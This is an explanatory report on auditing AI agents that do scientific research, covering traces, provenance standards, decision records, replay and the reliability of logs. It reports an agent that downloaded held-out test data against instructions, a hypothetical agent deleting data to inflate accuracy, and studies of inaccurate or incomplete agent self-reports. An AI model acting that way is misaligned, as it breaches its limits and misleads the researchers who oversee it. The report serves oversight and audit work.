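# Governing what autonomous agents execute in research: audit trails, human sign-off and the limits of traceability

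## How agents carry out research and what it means to audit them

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, performs it with a software tool or an instrument, and uses the result to decide what to do next. Unlike a chatbot, DeBonis writes in *AI Agents in Science*, an agent plans and executes a task of many steps and coordinates other software. Scientists now use agents to search the literature, choose and run analyses, operate instruments and draft papers, often with nobody watching each step. Auditing this work means establishing what the agent did and whether the result deserves belief, using records that someone else can examine.

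### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and most research agents work in much the same way. A person types an instruction. The program around the model, called a harness or scaffold, combines the instruction with a list of available tools, standing rules and a description of the working environment, and sends the text to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the text so far and sends the longer text to the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call.

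The model only emits text and the harness carries out the actions, so the harness is the natural place to keep an audit record. A single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls, after which the user sees one short message saying that the job is done. The model writes that message, and the main product of the run may be files that the message barely mentions. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, part of which is encrypted. Late in a long run, the model may therefore be working from a condensed history, and a group that saves only the final state of the conversation can lose the early steps.

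### What agents now do in research

In computational research, an agent can carry a question through many rounds of work. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent directs several others. The lead agent takes a hypothesis, requests code, data analysis or a literature search, and uses the others' reports to frame its next request. Between rounds, a scientist can pick or rewrite the next hypothesis, or leave that choice to the system. Running without a scientist on about 40,000 labelled light curves (records of how a star's brightness changes), the system built a classifier for seven kinds of variable star with a balanced accuracy of 86.2%, compared with 83.6% for a model that used expert-designed features. A long project like this generates tens of thousands of lines of code, more than any scientist will read before each decision.

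Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, ran agents on an X-ray beamline at Brookhaven National Laboratory for more than 50 active hours, under high-level guidance from a single scientist. One agent operated the beamline, another analysed the scattering data, and a third used a statistical model of the sample to choose where to measure next. Established scientific packages did the numerical work. The researchers kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents, and had language models label them. By that labelling, 61–67% of messages involved interpretation or judgement (the rest were relays and acknowledgements), and about half of all decisions drew on another participant's input. An auditor may therefore be unable to attribute a decision to a single agent, and a list of instrument commands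 alone would omit much of what the auditor wants to know.

Arai (2026), in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, describes agents that also chose the research question. They derived a theoretical result about quantum spins in diamond and designed experiments to test it. The first experiment agreed with the theory, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal had drifted during data collection. The agents classed the result as inconclusive and revised the measurement protocol but not the acceptance criteria. The revised experiment passed. Someone who saw only this final success would need a dated record of the criteria to tell whether the agents had loosened them after the first attempt.

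Google has a prototype for biology that builds some of the record-keeping into the robot's control software. According to *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), the software keeps a digital copy of the workbench, including liquid volumes, reagents and remaining pipette tips. Before the robot moves, the software checks for problems such as collisions and mismatched containers. It also stores video and action logs. In one screening experiment, the system mistook a molecule for an improvement until a control experiment showed that it did not recognise its target. Researchers still review the designs and supervise the robot.

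It is unclear how far these successes generalise. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that laboratories have confirmed several findings from AI systems, but calls the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". Each biological test is slow and expensive, and gives only partial information.

### An invented example and the terms it needs

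In a hypothetical case, a chemistry group gives an agent a spreadsheet with the composition and measured activity of 200 catalysts and asks it to find better ones. The agent cleans the data, trains four models that predict activity from composition, and reports the best one with its accuracy. It uses that model to rank untested compositions and asks to synthesise the top 12 on the group's robot. The chemist in charge sees a short report, a chart and the request to run the synthesis.

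| Term | Meaning | In the catalyst case |
|---|---|---|
| Run | One continuous piece of work by an agent, from the instruction to the final output | Everything from the instruction to the last output, including the request for 12 syntheses |
| Artifact | Anything a run produces and keeps | The cleaned data, the scripts, the four models, the chart, the report |
| Trace | The time-ordered record of a run: model inputs and outputs, tool calls, code, files and results | Every command the agent issued, in order, with its output |
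| Provenance | The recorded links that show which data, step and actor produced a given result | The path from the reported accuracy back to a script, a model and particular rows of the spreadsheet |
| Approval point | A place where the agent must stop until a named person decides | The robot stays idle until the chemist accepts or refuses the syntheses |
| Audit trail | A trace together with the human decisions about the run, kept so that someone else can check it | The trace, plus who approved the syntheses, when, and on what information |

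A trace does not automatically supply provenance. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, illustrate this with a six-hour run whose log accurately records more than 800 events but does not show which experiment supports which claim in the manuscript. Provenance standards such as the World Wide Web Consortium's PROV help by linking each object to the activity that produced it and to the person or program responsible.

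Even a complete record of how a claim was produced may not show that the evidence supports it. A sentence can be traced through a draft to a dataset that contradicts it. Yin and colleagues therefore propose storing each scientific claim separately, with links to its evidence (to the exact value where possible) and to the verdict of whoever checked it. Their example is a claimed accuracy gain of 4.2 percentage points where the experiment log shows a smaller gain or none. With the claim and the logged value side by side, a reviewer can find the error without reading every model call. The seismology system in *TRACE* (2026) already keeps a structured record of what it received and executed, how it checked and revised its outputs, and how the checked observations were used in the final interpretation.

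### Three questions a checker may ask

The chemist who received the request can ask what the agent did, whether the work was sound, and why the agent did it that way. People can easily mistake a good answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

A complete trace establishes what the agent did during the run, such as whether it trained only the four models it reported or forty, and whether it removed any of the 200 catalysts before training. The agent's own summary is not enough to establish these facts.

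Whether the result is sound is a scientific question. Suppose the trace confirms that the agent trained exactly four models on the full data and compared them on the same held-out catalysts. The best model's measured accuracy is probably still slightly too high, because picking the highest of four scores favours a lucky one. The 12 candidates may also be very different from anything in the spreadsheet, where the model's accuracy is untested. Studies reviewed by Luthra and colleagues have found that traces help auditors find faults like these. More logging would not fix them, however, and the chemist needs statistical judgement, fresh test data or an experiment.

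Asking why an agent did something means asking what caused it. Suppose the agent dropped nine catalysts, and the trace shows that the model wrote that their values looked like measurement errors. The trace proves that the model wrote this, but not that the odd values led to the deletion. The agent may have dropped the catalysts because doing so raised the accuracy score, and the stated reason may only be a plausible explanation. Researchers have found grounds to doubt that written reasoning reflects what determined a model's output. Benchmarks don't help either. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmark scores show whether an agent succeeded, but not how or why.

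People can make many decisions without knowing why an agent acted as it did. If the chemist can see that nine rows were deleted, restore them and retrain the models, the cause of the deletion hardly matters for these 12 syntheses. It matters much more when the group considers letting the agent work unsupervised next time, because the group would then be relying on the agent's behaviour in cases nobody has looked at.

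There is some disagreement about how easy a claim must be to check before the word "auditable" applies. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) requires that independent reviewers be able to verify a claim with far less effort than it took to generate, or *E*<sub>verify</sub> ≪ *E*<sub>generate</sub>, using only the agent's outputs, structured provenance and the cited sources. A system fails if reviewers must re-execute experiments or reconstruct the reasoning from logs by hand. The paper's example is the AI Scientist, an early end-to-end research system whose evaluators spent hours in its code and logs to work out what it had actually optimised.

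Queen and colleagues set a more permissive standard. They call a system transparent if it records every action and preserves the state behind each finding, and auditable if people can also interrogate that record, which they take to include reproducing results. This standard looks better when reproducing a result takes little computing. Retraining four small models on 200 rows might take minutes, and could expose errors that a provenance graph would miss. The case for the strict standard is stronger for the 12 syntheses, because repeating them would use up reagents and robot time.

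### Earlier systems with inspectable reasons

People could trace the reasoning of some earlier automated science systems. DENDRAL, a program that dates from 1965, inferred the structure of organic molecules from mass spectra, measurements of the fragments a molecule breaks into. As Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) describe in *DENDRAL*, an algorithm defined all the arrangements of a given set of atoms that the rules of chemical valence allow, and further rules, drawn from the knowledge of expert chemists, narrowed the search. The rules were stored in a knowledge base separate from the code that applied them, so people could edit the knowledge without changing the code. If DENDRAL rejected a structure, a chemist could find the rule responsible and dispute it.

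The Robot Scientist project carried this openness into the laboratory. Its robot Adam, in service from the end of 2005 according to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, looked for the yeast genes behind "orphan" enzymes, meaning enzymes that biologists know to exist without knowing which gene encodes them. Adam generated hypotheses from a logical model of yeast metabolism and gene databases, and stored them in Prolog, a logic programming language. Soldatova and Rzhetsky (2011), in *Representation of research hypotheses*, give this one:

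`encodes(yer152c,ec.2.6.1.39).`

The hypothesis states that the gene YER152C encodes an enzyme of class 2.6.1.39. Adam recorded the negation, `not_encodes(yer152c,ec.2.6.1.39)`, as a separate statement. A robot that handles yeast and chemicals cannot observe "encoding", so Adam deduced consequences that the robot could test, such as `affects_growth(c00047,delta YER152C)`, which means that adding lysine (C00047) should affect the growth of a strain that lacks the gene. The robot grew that strain and ordinary yeast, each with and without the compound, and compared the growth rates.

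The resulting record contains 9,312 research units (studies, trials, replicates and so on) nested ten levels deep, according to King, Liakata and colleagues (2011) in *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*. They compare its structure to the trace of a computer program. A reader can follow a single reading of a yeast culture's cloudiness back to the hypothesis behind the experiment. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes, and 12 passed at the usual 5% significance level.

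Adam's record answered the why question because the system used the same hypotheses it stored. Its software modules exchanged these statements, and its procedure for choosing experiments weighed the probability of each hypothesis against the cost of testing. A language-model agent also writes down hypotheses, in much more readable English, but it generates them with a network that nobody can read as a set of rules. The text may influence the next action without fully accounting for it. Ríos-García and colleagues, who draw the contrast with DENDRAL, call the process by which such agents reach conclusions "largely inaccessible to scrutiny".

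The openness of the older systems came with a narrow scope, and neither Adam nor DENDRAL could have handled the catalyst spreadsheet. Adam worked in a closed world with a finite number of reactions, compounds and yeast strains. DENDRAL relied on a single notation for all its hypotheses, which Lindsay and colleagues identify as an important limit on where its methods apply.

### What research groups release

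Because an agent's reasons are hard to determine, the record of its actions matters more, and outsiders can check only what a group publishes. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed what groups have published. They screened 125 candidate works, mostly from 2023 to June 2026, and coded 24 runnable systems from the full text of the papers. Most of the systems do computational research.

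| Disclosure | Systems (of 24) |
|---|---|
| At least one point where a human enters the process | 21 (88%) |
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How the reported result was selected | 16 (67%) |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |
| Any method for checking novelty | 9 (38%) |

A random seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices so that others can repeat them. The gap between 83% and 38% is more serious for agents than for ordinary software. In a conventional analysis, the script and the data largely determine the result. An agent system's code defines the loop and the tools, but the model makes the choices during the run, and a second run may go differently. If the catalyst group published only its agent's code and prompts, outsiders could not tell whether there had been four models or forty.

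The 38% figure is also generous. For a reviewer's checklist, Ding and colleagues define a trace as a seed plus the prompts, tool calls, model and outputs needed to reconstruct the run. Their full table lists both seeds and traces for only two of the nine systems.

The survey's figures should be read with caution. One person did the main coding, and a second coder independently labelled ten of the systems. The two agreed on 90% of the labels for released artifacts, but on only 60% each for novelty checks and result selection, and 50% for the level of autonomy. The second coder worked only from abstracts, which Ding and colleagues note rarely mention seeds or traces, so even the 90% is weak evidence that the first coder read the papers correctly. Ding and colleagues also did not try to rerun the repositories, so the 83% may include code that does not work. With only 24 systems in the sample,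 reclassifying one changes a percentage by about four points.

Despite these caveats, the overall pattern probably holds: code release is common and trace release is much rarer. The pattern remains when the two systems that predate modern language models are excluded (9 of the remaining 22, or 41%, release seeds or traces). The percentages for novelty and selection are less reliable, and Ding and colleagues treat them as directional only. They also expect the exact rates to become outdated quickly, and the survey's June 2026 cut-off already predates the beamline and diamond experiments.

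## Recording what the agent did

A group that wants a usable trace has to set up recording before the run starts, because much of what an auditor will need exists only briefly. Unless the harness saves them, the text the model received on a given call, a web page as the agent read it, and the first version of a script the agent later overwrote may all be gone by the end of the day.

### What to capture at each step

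For recording purposes, a step is one model call together with any tool call that follows from it. The harness should save the whole text sent to the model, including retrieved documents, because it adds far more text to the sentence a person types. *Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon team, 2026) describes AFS, the team's platform for research projects that last for days, which assembles the model's input from eleven layers. These include standing instructions, the project's memory file, material from earlier runs and documents retrieved from a knowledge base. If one of those documents was wrong and the model relied on it, a copy of the typed sentence wouldn't help anyone find the mistake.

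The record should include the model's version as well as its name, since a provider may later use the same name for a newer model. It should also include the settings: the temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word), the tools available and the random seed, if the provider accepts one. Some of these values will be unavailable. When a provider does not report a figure, AFS writes "unknown" in its cost ledger rather than zero. This practice is worth adopting for every field, because a missing record of intervention does not show that nobody intervened.

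The record of a tool call needs the arguments and the full output, including any errors. It also needs the code as it stood at the time (an agent may rewrite the same script five times in an hour), the software environment, and the start and end times. Most of this takes little space. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) includes a record from a chemistry calculation on the Frontier supercomputer. It lists the task and its workflow, the two fragments left when a carbon–hydrogen bond breaks, the resulting bond energy, the machine, the processor load before and after, and two timestamps 57 milliseconds apart. The energy appears as 98.65 with no unit, so a reader has to know the convention or look it up.

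Human interventions need their own log entries. In one 50-hour AFS project, the investigator gave the system at least 23 numbered instructions. If the log left these out, an auditor would credit or blame the agent for choices that a person made. Yin and colleagues also warn that a later autonomous step can overwrite a human correction. A reader can detect this only if the log records the correction as an event and links it to whatever it changed.

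Here are two steps from the invented catalyst run, with every field filled in.

| Field | Step 9: clean the data | Step 31: choose candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:11 to 14:02:19 | 14:40:05 to 14:41:22 |
| Model and version | The provider's dated identifier | The same |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0; provider accepts no seed; six tools on offer | The same |
| Exact input | `input_009.txt`: standing instructions, the chemist's request, 20 rows of the spreadsheet, the output of step 8 | `input_031.txt`: standing instructions, the chemist's request, a summary of steps 1–25, the full output of steps 26–30 |
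| Model's output | "Nine activity values look like measurement errors", then a tool call | "Model 3 performed best, so I will rank with it", then a tool call |
| Tool call | `python clean.py --drop 17,23,58,61,90,104,133,171,188` | `python rank.py --model model_3 --top 12` |
| Code | `clean.py`, second version | `rank.py`, first version |
| Environment | Container image, library versions, processor type | The same |
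| Data used | `catalysts.csv`, 200 rows | `model_3`, from step 24; `candidates.csv`, 4,000 untested compositions |
| Data produced | `catalysts_clean.csv`, 191 rows | `shortlist.csv`, 12 rows |
| Result | Finished without error | Finished without error |
| Human intervention | None | Agent asked the chemist for approval at 14:41:22; no decision yet |

In a real record, each file name would come with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so that a reader can check whether the file on disk is still the one the agent used. The row for the exact input is important because by step 31 the model was working from a summary of the first 25 steps, and only the saved input shows whether that summary still mentioned the nine deleted catalysts.

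### W3C PROV and PROV-AGENT

The table describes each step well but doesn't show how step 9 bears on step 31. PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard, provides a vocabulary for such links. It has three core classes. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset, a script or a figure. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears responsibility for an activity, so both the chemist and the AI system count as agents.

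A small set of relations connects the three classes. In PROV's notation, step 9 includes these statements:

```
used(clean_run, catalysts.csv)
wasGeneratedBy(catalysts_clean.csv, clean_run)
wasAssociatedWith(clean_run, catalyst_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(catalyst_agent, chemist)
```

The AI system carried out the cleaning run on the chemist's behalf. The run used the original spreadsheet and generated the clean one. Both data relations point backwards in time, from an activity to its inputs and from a result to the activity that made it. A program can therefore start at the shortlist and follow the links back through the ranking, the third model, its training run and the clean data to the original 200 rows.

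Plain PROV has no class for a prompt or a model call. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, add them as special cases of the existing classes, so that software which already understands PROV can still process the result. An AI agent becomes a kind of PROV agent. A model call becomes an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model (with its provider, name and temperature) and generates a response. A tool execution becomes another activity, with a link to the model call that preceded it. For step 9, this adds:

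```
used(model_call_9, prompt_9)
wasGeneratedBy(response_9, model_call_9)
wasAttributedTo(response_9, catalyst_agent)
wasInformedBy(clean_run, model_call_9)
```

The agent's choices are now recorded in the same graph as the data. Many agent frameworks already log prompts and responses, but separately from the rest of the workflow, so a reader cannot trace a bad response to the results it affected.

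Souza and colleagues built PROV-AGENT around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of the part, a physics model predicts the consequences of several control settings, an analysis routine scores them, and a language model picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, and a part can have thousands of layers, so one bad decision can spread through the whole print. An engineer can use the PROV-AGENT graph to trace a strange decision at layer 2 back to the exact prompt and response behind it, the available scores and the original sensor readings. The engineer can also query the graph forwards to list every later decision that the bad one affected. The catalyst group would want this forward query as soon as somebody doubted the nine deletions, and it would return all four models, the reported accuracy, the shortlist and the 12 requested syntheses.

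The evidence for PROV-AGENT is a demonstration. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the queries ran on a workflow that imitates the real one. Souza and colleagues did not measure how many events the system misses or whether people find errors faster with it. Capture also depends on programmers marking each tool function with a line of code and routing model calls through a wrapper, which cannot record calls that bypass it.

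The relation `wasInformedBy` is also weaker than its name suggests. It establishes only that information passed from the model call to the tool. One of the paper's example queries is meant to retrieve "the reasoning behind the decision", but it returns the scores and the text the model wrote, which may not be the real reason.

### Decision provenance

The graph links the shortlist back to the spreadsheet, but it doesn't show why the agent ranked candidates with the third model instead of the first. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, reviews workflows in which a model's output changes what runs next, and argues that every such branch needs its own record, called decision provenance. To understand such a choice, a reader needs the model and its version, the exact input and how the software prepared it, the settings, any estimate of uncertainty, the decision rule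 or threshold, and the action that followed.

For the choice among the four catalyst models, the record would hold all four scores, the rule (the highest score wins) and the winner. Suppose the scores were 0.79, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.85. The chemist can see that model 3 beat model 4 by only 0.01, and can ask whether model 4 would have proposed the same 12 compositions. If the log kept only the winner, the chemist would not know to ask. Alnasir makes a similar point about drug screening, where predictions that need little compute discard most candidate molecules before the compute-heavy simulations begin. The model and threshold that removed a molecule affect how the final shortlist should be read, so they have to stay in the record along with the molecules that passed.

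How much a decision record explains depends on what made the decision. If a script picked the highest of four scores, the record contains the entire reason, and anyone can apply the rule again and get model 3. If the language model decided, as with the nine deletions, the record contains what the model read, what it wrote and what happened next, but no rule that anyone could reapply. A group can turn some of the model's decisions into rules that others can reapply by requiring the agent to write its exclusion criterion as code before using it, for example "drop any catalyst whose repeat measurements differ by more than 30%". It would remain unclear why the model proposed 30%, but the chemist could check that the script applied the rule evenly and see what happens at 20% or 40%.

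A log should record an agent's plans separately from its actions. Provenance researchers call the planned structure of a workflow "prospective provenance" and the record of what ran "retrospective provenance". If an agent says it will run five rounds of cross-validation but runs only three, a reader can mistake the plan for what happened when the log mixes the two.

Some details remain unsettled. PROV-AGENT is designed mainly for systems that take prompts, but a numerical predictor like model 3 takes none, and its predictions still determine which compositions reach the robot. Alnasir also asks whether a retrained model should count as a new component or a new state of the old one. The catalyst group would face this question as soon as the agent retrained model 3 on the first synthesis results.

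### Artifacts as the unit of record

The records described so far are organized by step. Yin and colleagues, whose six-hour example run left hundreds of accurate but unhelpful log entries, propose organizing the record around artifacts instead. Each dataset, script, model, draft or physical sample gets a permanent identifier, a type, a creation time and a hash or a pointer to its contents. Each event is recorded with the parent artifacts it started from, the child artifacts it produced, and the person, program or instrument responsible. These links between parents and children form an artifact's lineage.

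The proposal also attaches evaluations to artifacts. An ordinary experiment log may record an accuracy of 0.86 for the run as a whole, so a reader has to guess which of several models it refers to. Under the proposal, the score is attached to model 3, with the name and version of the script that computed it. If a later script gives 0.83, the record keeps both scores. Rejected artifacts stay in the record too. If the agent trained forty models and reported four, the record would still include the other thirty-six, each with its score and the event that discarded it.

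Laboratory work is a strong argument for this design. Measurements on the 12 synthesised catalysts might arrive three weeks after the agent's run ended. A log organised around model calls has no natural place for them, because no call is open when they arrive. A record organised around samples can attach each measurement to its sample whenever it arrives, and can later link a manuscript claim to that measurement.

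The proposal is compatible with PROV and ordinary logs. Artifacts translate into PROV entities and events into activities, and detailed call logs remain useful for debugging. The proposal mainly specifies what a system must record, so that two laboratories could exchange traces and run the same queries on them. At present, two teams can log every model call and still have no common way to find which results lack evidence.

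Yin and colleagues say the hardest problem is deciding what counts as an artifact. An agent may write hundreds of scratch files. If every one gets an identifier, the family tree becomes as unreadable as the log it was meant to improve on. If the agent or the harness instead selects the important files, it may leave out one that later matters. The proposal is also untested. To evaluate it, they suggest giving auditors traces with and without the new structure and comparing how quickly the auditors find unsupported claims.

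### Logs, graphs and saved states

Records of agent runs take three main forms. The simplest is a flat log, a file to which the harness appends each event in order. A flat log adds little overhead, suits any kind of agent, and preserves details that nobody thought to ask about in advance. However, it shows the order of events much better than how they depend on one another. In the catalyst run, step 31 depends on step 24 and indirectly on step 9, but a reader of the log sees only the order in which those steps occurred.

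A graph can show how the steps in an agent's work depend on one another. *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws one while the agent works, so that a scientist can follow the research and see where a failure started. The working agent reports each subtask it completes, and a second program, the Monitor Agent, reconstructs the graph from those reports. The two are separate so that the graph software can work with different agent platforms. Domain experts who tried the system said it helped them understand the agent's work. This doesn't show that they would catch more mistakes, since a clear graph can raise people's confidence whether or not it is accurate.

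How far an auditor can trust the links in a record depends on where they come from. PROV-AGENT records a link when a marked function receives an input or returns an output, so the link reflects something the software observed. A monitor that reconstructs the structure from an agent's reports has to infer the links, so it can miss one or add a false one. It also depends on what the agent chose to report. *AgentGraph* (Wu, Cho and Villalobos, 2026) partly addresses these problems by building its graph from execution logs and tying every element to the exact stretch of log behind it, so that readers can check it. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) also builds a structured representation from agent trajectories, and uses it to align runs that diverged and show dependencies that a chronological log hides. Nobody can check either system's output unless the underlying logs are kept.

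DiscoveryAgent, the system that classified variable stars, stores enough to restore an earlier state as well as to review it. Queen and colleagues save its state at every query, meaning each request from the lead agent to another agent. One file holds the agents' conversations, the intermediate results, the report so far and the configuration, and a second presents the query and its result in readable form. Separately, Git, a version-control program, tracks the code, data and figures. Each Git entry is labeled with its round and query, so a reviewer can match the agents' conversations to the files on disk at that moment. The record of each round also includes the list of candidate hypotheses, which preserves some of the alternatives the agents did not pursue.

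This storage was useful in a protein-modelling project. An audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded held-out test data despite an instruction not to. The researchers restored the state from the end of round 5, tightened the restrictions on file and internet access, and resumed from round 6. With only a log or a graph, they could have found where the problem began, but they would have had to rebuild the earlier state by hand or start over.

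Saved states also have limits. DiscoveryAgent saves one per query, and a single query can cover a whole session in which an agent writes and runs several scripts, so going back to the middle of a session takes more work. The parts of a saved state also have to match. Alnasir warns that if someone restores a simulation from one moment and the model steering it from another, the program may run without errors but follow a path that the original study never took. In the laboratory, restoring a state recovers the files but does not replace the reagents that were used.

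These designs work best together, with a flat log as the base, a graph computed from it for navigation, and saved states at the points where someone might want to resume. A group that can maintain only one should probably choose the log, because a program can build a graph from a good log later but can't recover details that a graph left out.

### Replaying, rerunning and reproducing

Even a complete log may not be enough to repeat the run. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software normally draws one at random. Many providers offer no way to make these draws repeatable. Turning the randomness down does not fully solve the problem, because the chips that run large models can round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen.

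Even a small chance of divergence at each turn makes a long run unlikely to repeat exactly. The 50-hour AFS project took 2,021 model turns. If the model had a 99.9% chance of making the same choice at each turn on a second attempt, independently of the other turns, the chance of following the same path throughout would be 0.999<sup>2021</sup>, or about 13%. Many divergences, such as a different variable name, would be harmless, but some would not.

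The model and the web pages an agent used can also change or disappear after the run. The provider may retire the model, and an archived log cannot restore it. A web search returns different pages a month later, and a page at the same address may have new text. Saving a copy of each page during the run preserves what the agent read, but a new run that searches the live web will still find different material.

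The record may also lack context that the system never stored. When a conversation grows too long, DiscoveryAgent's lead agent continues from a model-written summary of the earlier turns, much as Codex does. AFS instead writes every tool result to a permanent log and gives the model a temporary view of that log, in which placeholders replace older results. This preserves the evidence, but a result's presence in the log does not establish that it was still in the model's input at a given step. *Research-Native by Construction* explains that when AFS resumes an interrupted run, it restores the messages but rebuilds the instructions and the list of tools from their current versions. The resumed run may therefore follow new rules. This is useful if the old rules contained a bug, but an auditor needs to know that they changed.

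A log allows playback, in which the harness returns the stored responses instead of calling the model. Playback is useful for testing the harness or walking a colleague through a run, but it doesn't show what the model would do if called again.

People often say "reproduce" for three activities that answer different questions.

| Activity | What the checker does | What success establishes in the catalyst case |
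|---|---|---|
| Replaying the run | Starts the agent again from the same input and lets the model choose | The agent tends to clean the data and pick a model in the same way |
| Rerunning the code | Executes the saved scripts on the saved data | The scripts and data do produce the reported accuracy |
| Reproducing the finding | Tests the claim with new data or a different method | The proposed catalysts really are more active |

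Success at one is little evidence of success at the others. If the agent was wrong to delete the nine catalysts, rerunning its code will delete them again and return the same inflated accuracy. A replay might keep all 200 rows, choose model 4 and still propose several of the same compositions, which would support those compositions better than an exact repeat would. Containers, which package software with the libraries it needs, help mostly with rerunning. Alnasir notes that a container image does not identify the training data, the model weights, the random seed or the branches the workflow took.

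Reproducing a finding also requires specifying what the finding is. AFS twice estimated the critical temperature of the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of interacting magnetic spins, which is known to be exactly 2.269185. The first study gave 2.268776 ± 0.000148. This was 2.8 standard errors from the exact value, and the study had set a limit of two in advance, so AFS recorded its hypothesis as refuted. A later study used smaller grids and a different averaging method and gave 2.266448 ± 0.006456. This estimate is further from the exact value but only 0.42 standard errors away, because its uncertainty is about 44 times larger. The two estimates are compatible, but the second would pass the test that the first failed, so the second study reproduced the first if the finding was the temperature, but not if it was the verdict on the hypothesis.

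Alnasir suggests that exact replay is sometimes the wrong goal for workflows that adapt as they go, and lists weaker standards: the same decisions, statistically equivalent results, or a reliable reconstruction of the evidence behind each decision. Authors should state which standard they claim to meet. The catalyst group would probably do best to keep code that reruns and a record of the evidence behind each branch, then test the finding by carrying out the syntheses. Exact replay would add little unless the group wanted to study the agent.

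### Volume, confidentiality and people in the logs

The text of a run takes up relatively little storage. The 50-hour AFS project comprised 67 runs and processed 200.9 million tokens, or about 800 megabytes at roughly four characters per token. Some 80% of this was text that the provider had already processed and cached, since every model call resends much of the earlier conversation. A harness that stores each passage once and refers to it afterwards could cut the volume to perhaps a fifth. Microscope images, video and trained models take up far more space, so a group may have to choose between keeping the full file and keeping only its hash.

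The main difficulty is reading the record. The 40 million tokens that remain after removing the cached text come to about 30 million words, which would take someone reading at 250 words a minute 2,000 hours, or about a working year. Another language model can't read the whole record either, because it soon exceeds what a model can take in at once. The provenance system in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* instead gives the model a compact description of the database fields and has it write a search query, so the amount of text the model needs to do this does not grow with the record. Yin and colleagues suggest tiered logging, with an identifier and a hash for most artifacts and fuller detail for the few that support important claims. The group has to decide in advance which artifacts those will be, and may guess wrong.

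A detailed log also gathers sensitive information in one place. It can contain unpublished results, a partner company's data, passwords that a tool happened to print, and a minute-by-minute record of what named employees approved. Alnasir points out that the products of a workflow, such as fine-tuned models, synthetic data and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), may retain information from restricted data. Access limits need to cover everything derived from that data, because rules that cover only the raw input and the published output leave these products unprotected.

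Data about people are even harder to manage. If an agent sorts interview transcripts for a health study, a participant's name in one transcript enters the prompt, is repeated in the input of every later call, and may also appear in a summary, an error message and the provider's own logs. If the participant withdraws, deleting the transcript removes only one of perhaps several hundred copies. Researchers should address this before the run by replacing names with codes, keeping the key where the agent cannot reach it, and checking that participants' consent covers sending their words to an outside provider. Removing names may not be enough, because a rare diagnosis and a home town can together identify someone.

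Deletion also conflicts with the purpose of an audit trail, which is to preserve a record of what happened. Yin and colleagues propose resolving this by storing contents separately from events. The group can then erase the text of a transcript but keep the entry that records that the agent read it, when it did so, and why the text is missing. Without that entry, a reviewer could not tell whether the evidence had been removed for privacy or had never existed.

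A hash that stays in the log after the data are deleted can still reveal the data if there are few possible values. A century contains only about 36,500 dates, so anyone who finds the plain hash of a participant's birth date can hash every possible date in well under a second and see which one matches. Mixing a secret random value into each hash prevents this, as long as the group stores the secret apart from the log and destroys it along with the data.

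## Protecting the record from gaps and alteration

How trustworthy a run's log is depends on who or what wrote it. If the catalyst agent reports that it cleaned the data and trained four models, it is describing its own conduct, so the report is weaker evidence than a log that the harness writes while executing each command, which the model does not compose. A record from a system outside both the model and the harness, such as the synthesis robot's controller, is stronger still.

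### Self-reports and system records

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of their actions in a collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. A report typically referred to about one logged action in eleven, and a language model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Reports were about as incomplete in sessions that went well as in those a person later had to correct, so an incomplete report did not indicate that a session had gone badly. Reports also tended to resemble the agent's plan more closely as the work departed further from it.

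A report can omit actions without being false, and one that mentioned every file the agent opened would be useless. The study also matches each claim to at most one action, so "I ran the tests after every edit" counts as reporting a single action. The study does not establish how often reports are false, because the language model that judged individual claims agreed with a human reader on only 55 of 99, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusion from its verdicts. False reports do occur, however. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes of misalignment (not of the sessions).

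Harness logs can also have gaps. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five harnesses while separate software recorded the messages between harness and model. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. The saved log contained nothing false and no sign that anything was missing. With one vendor's model, SWE-agent rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs. Across all the harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

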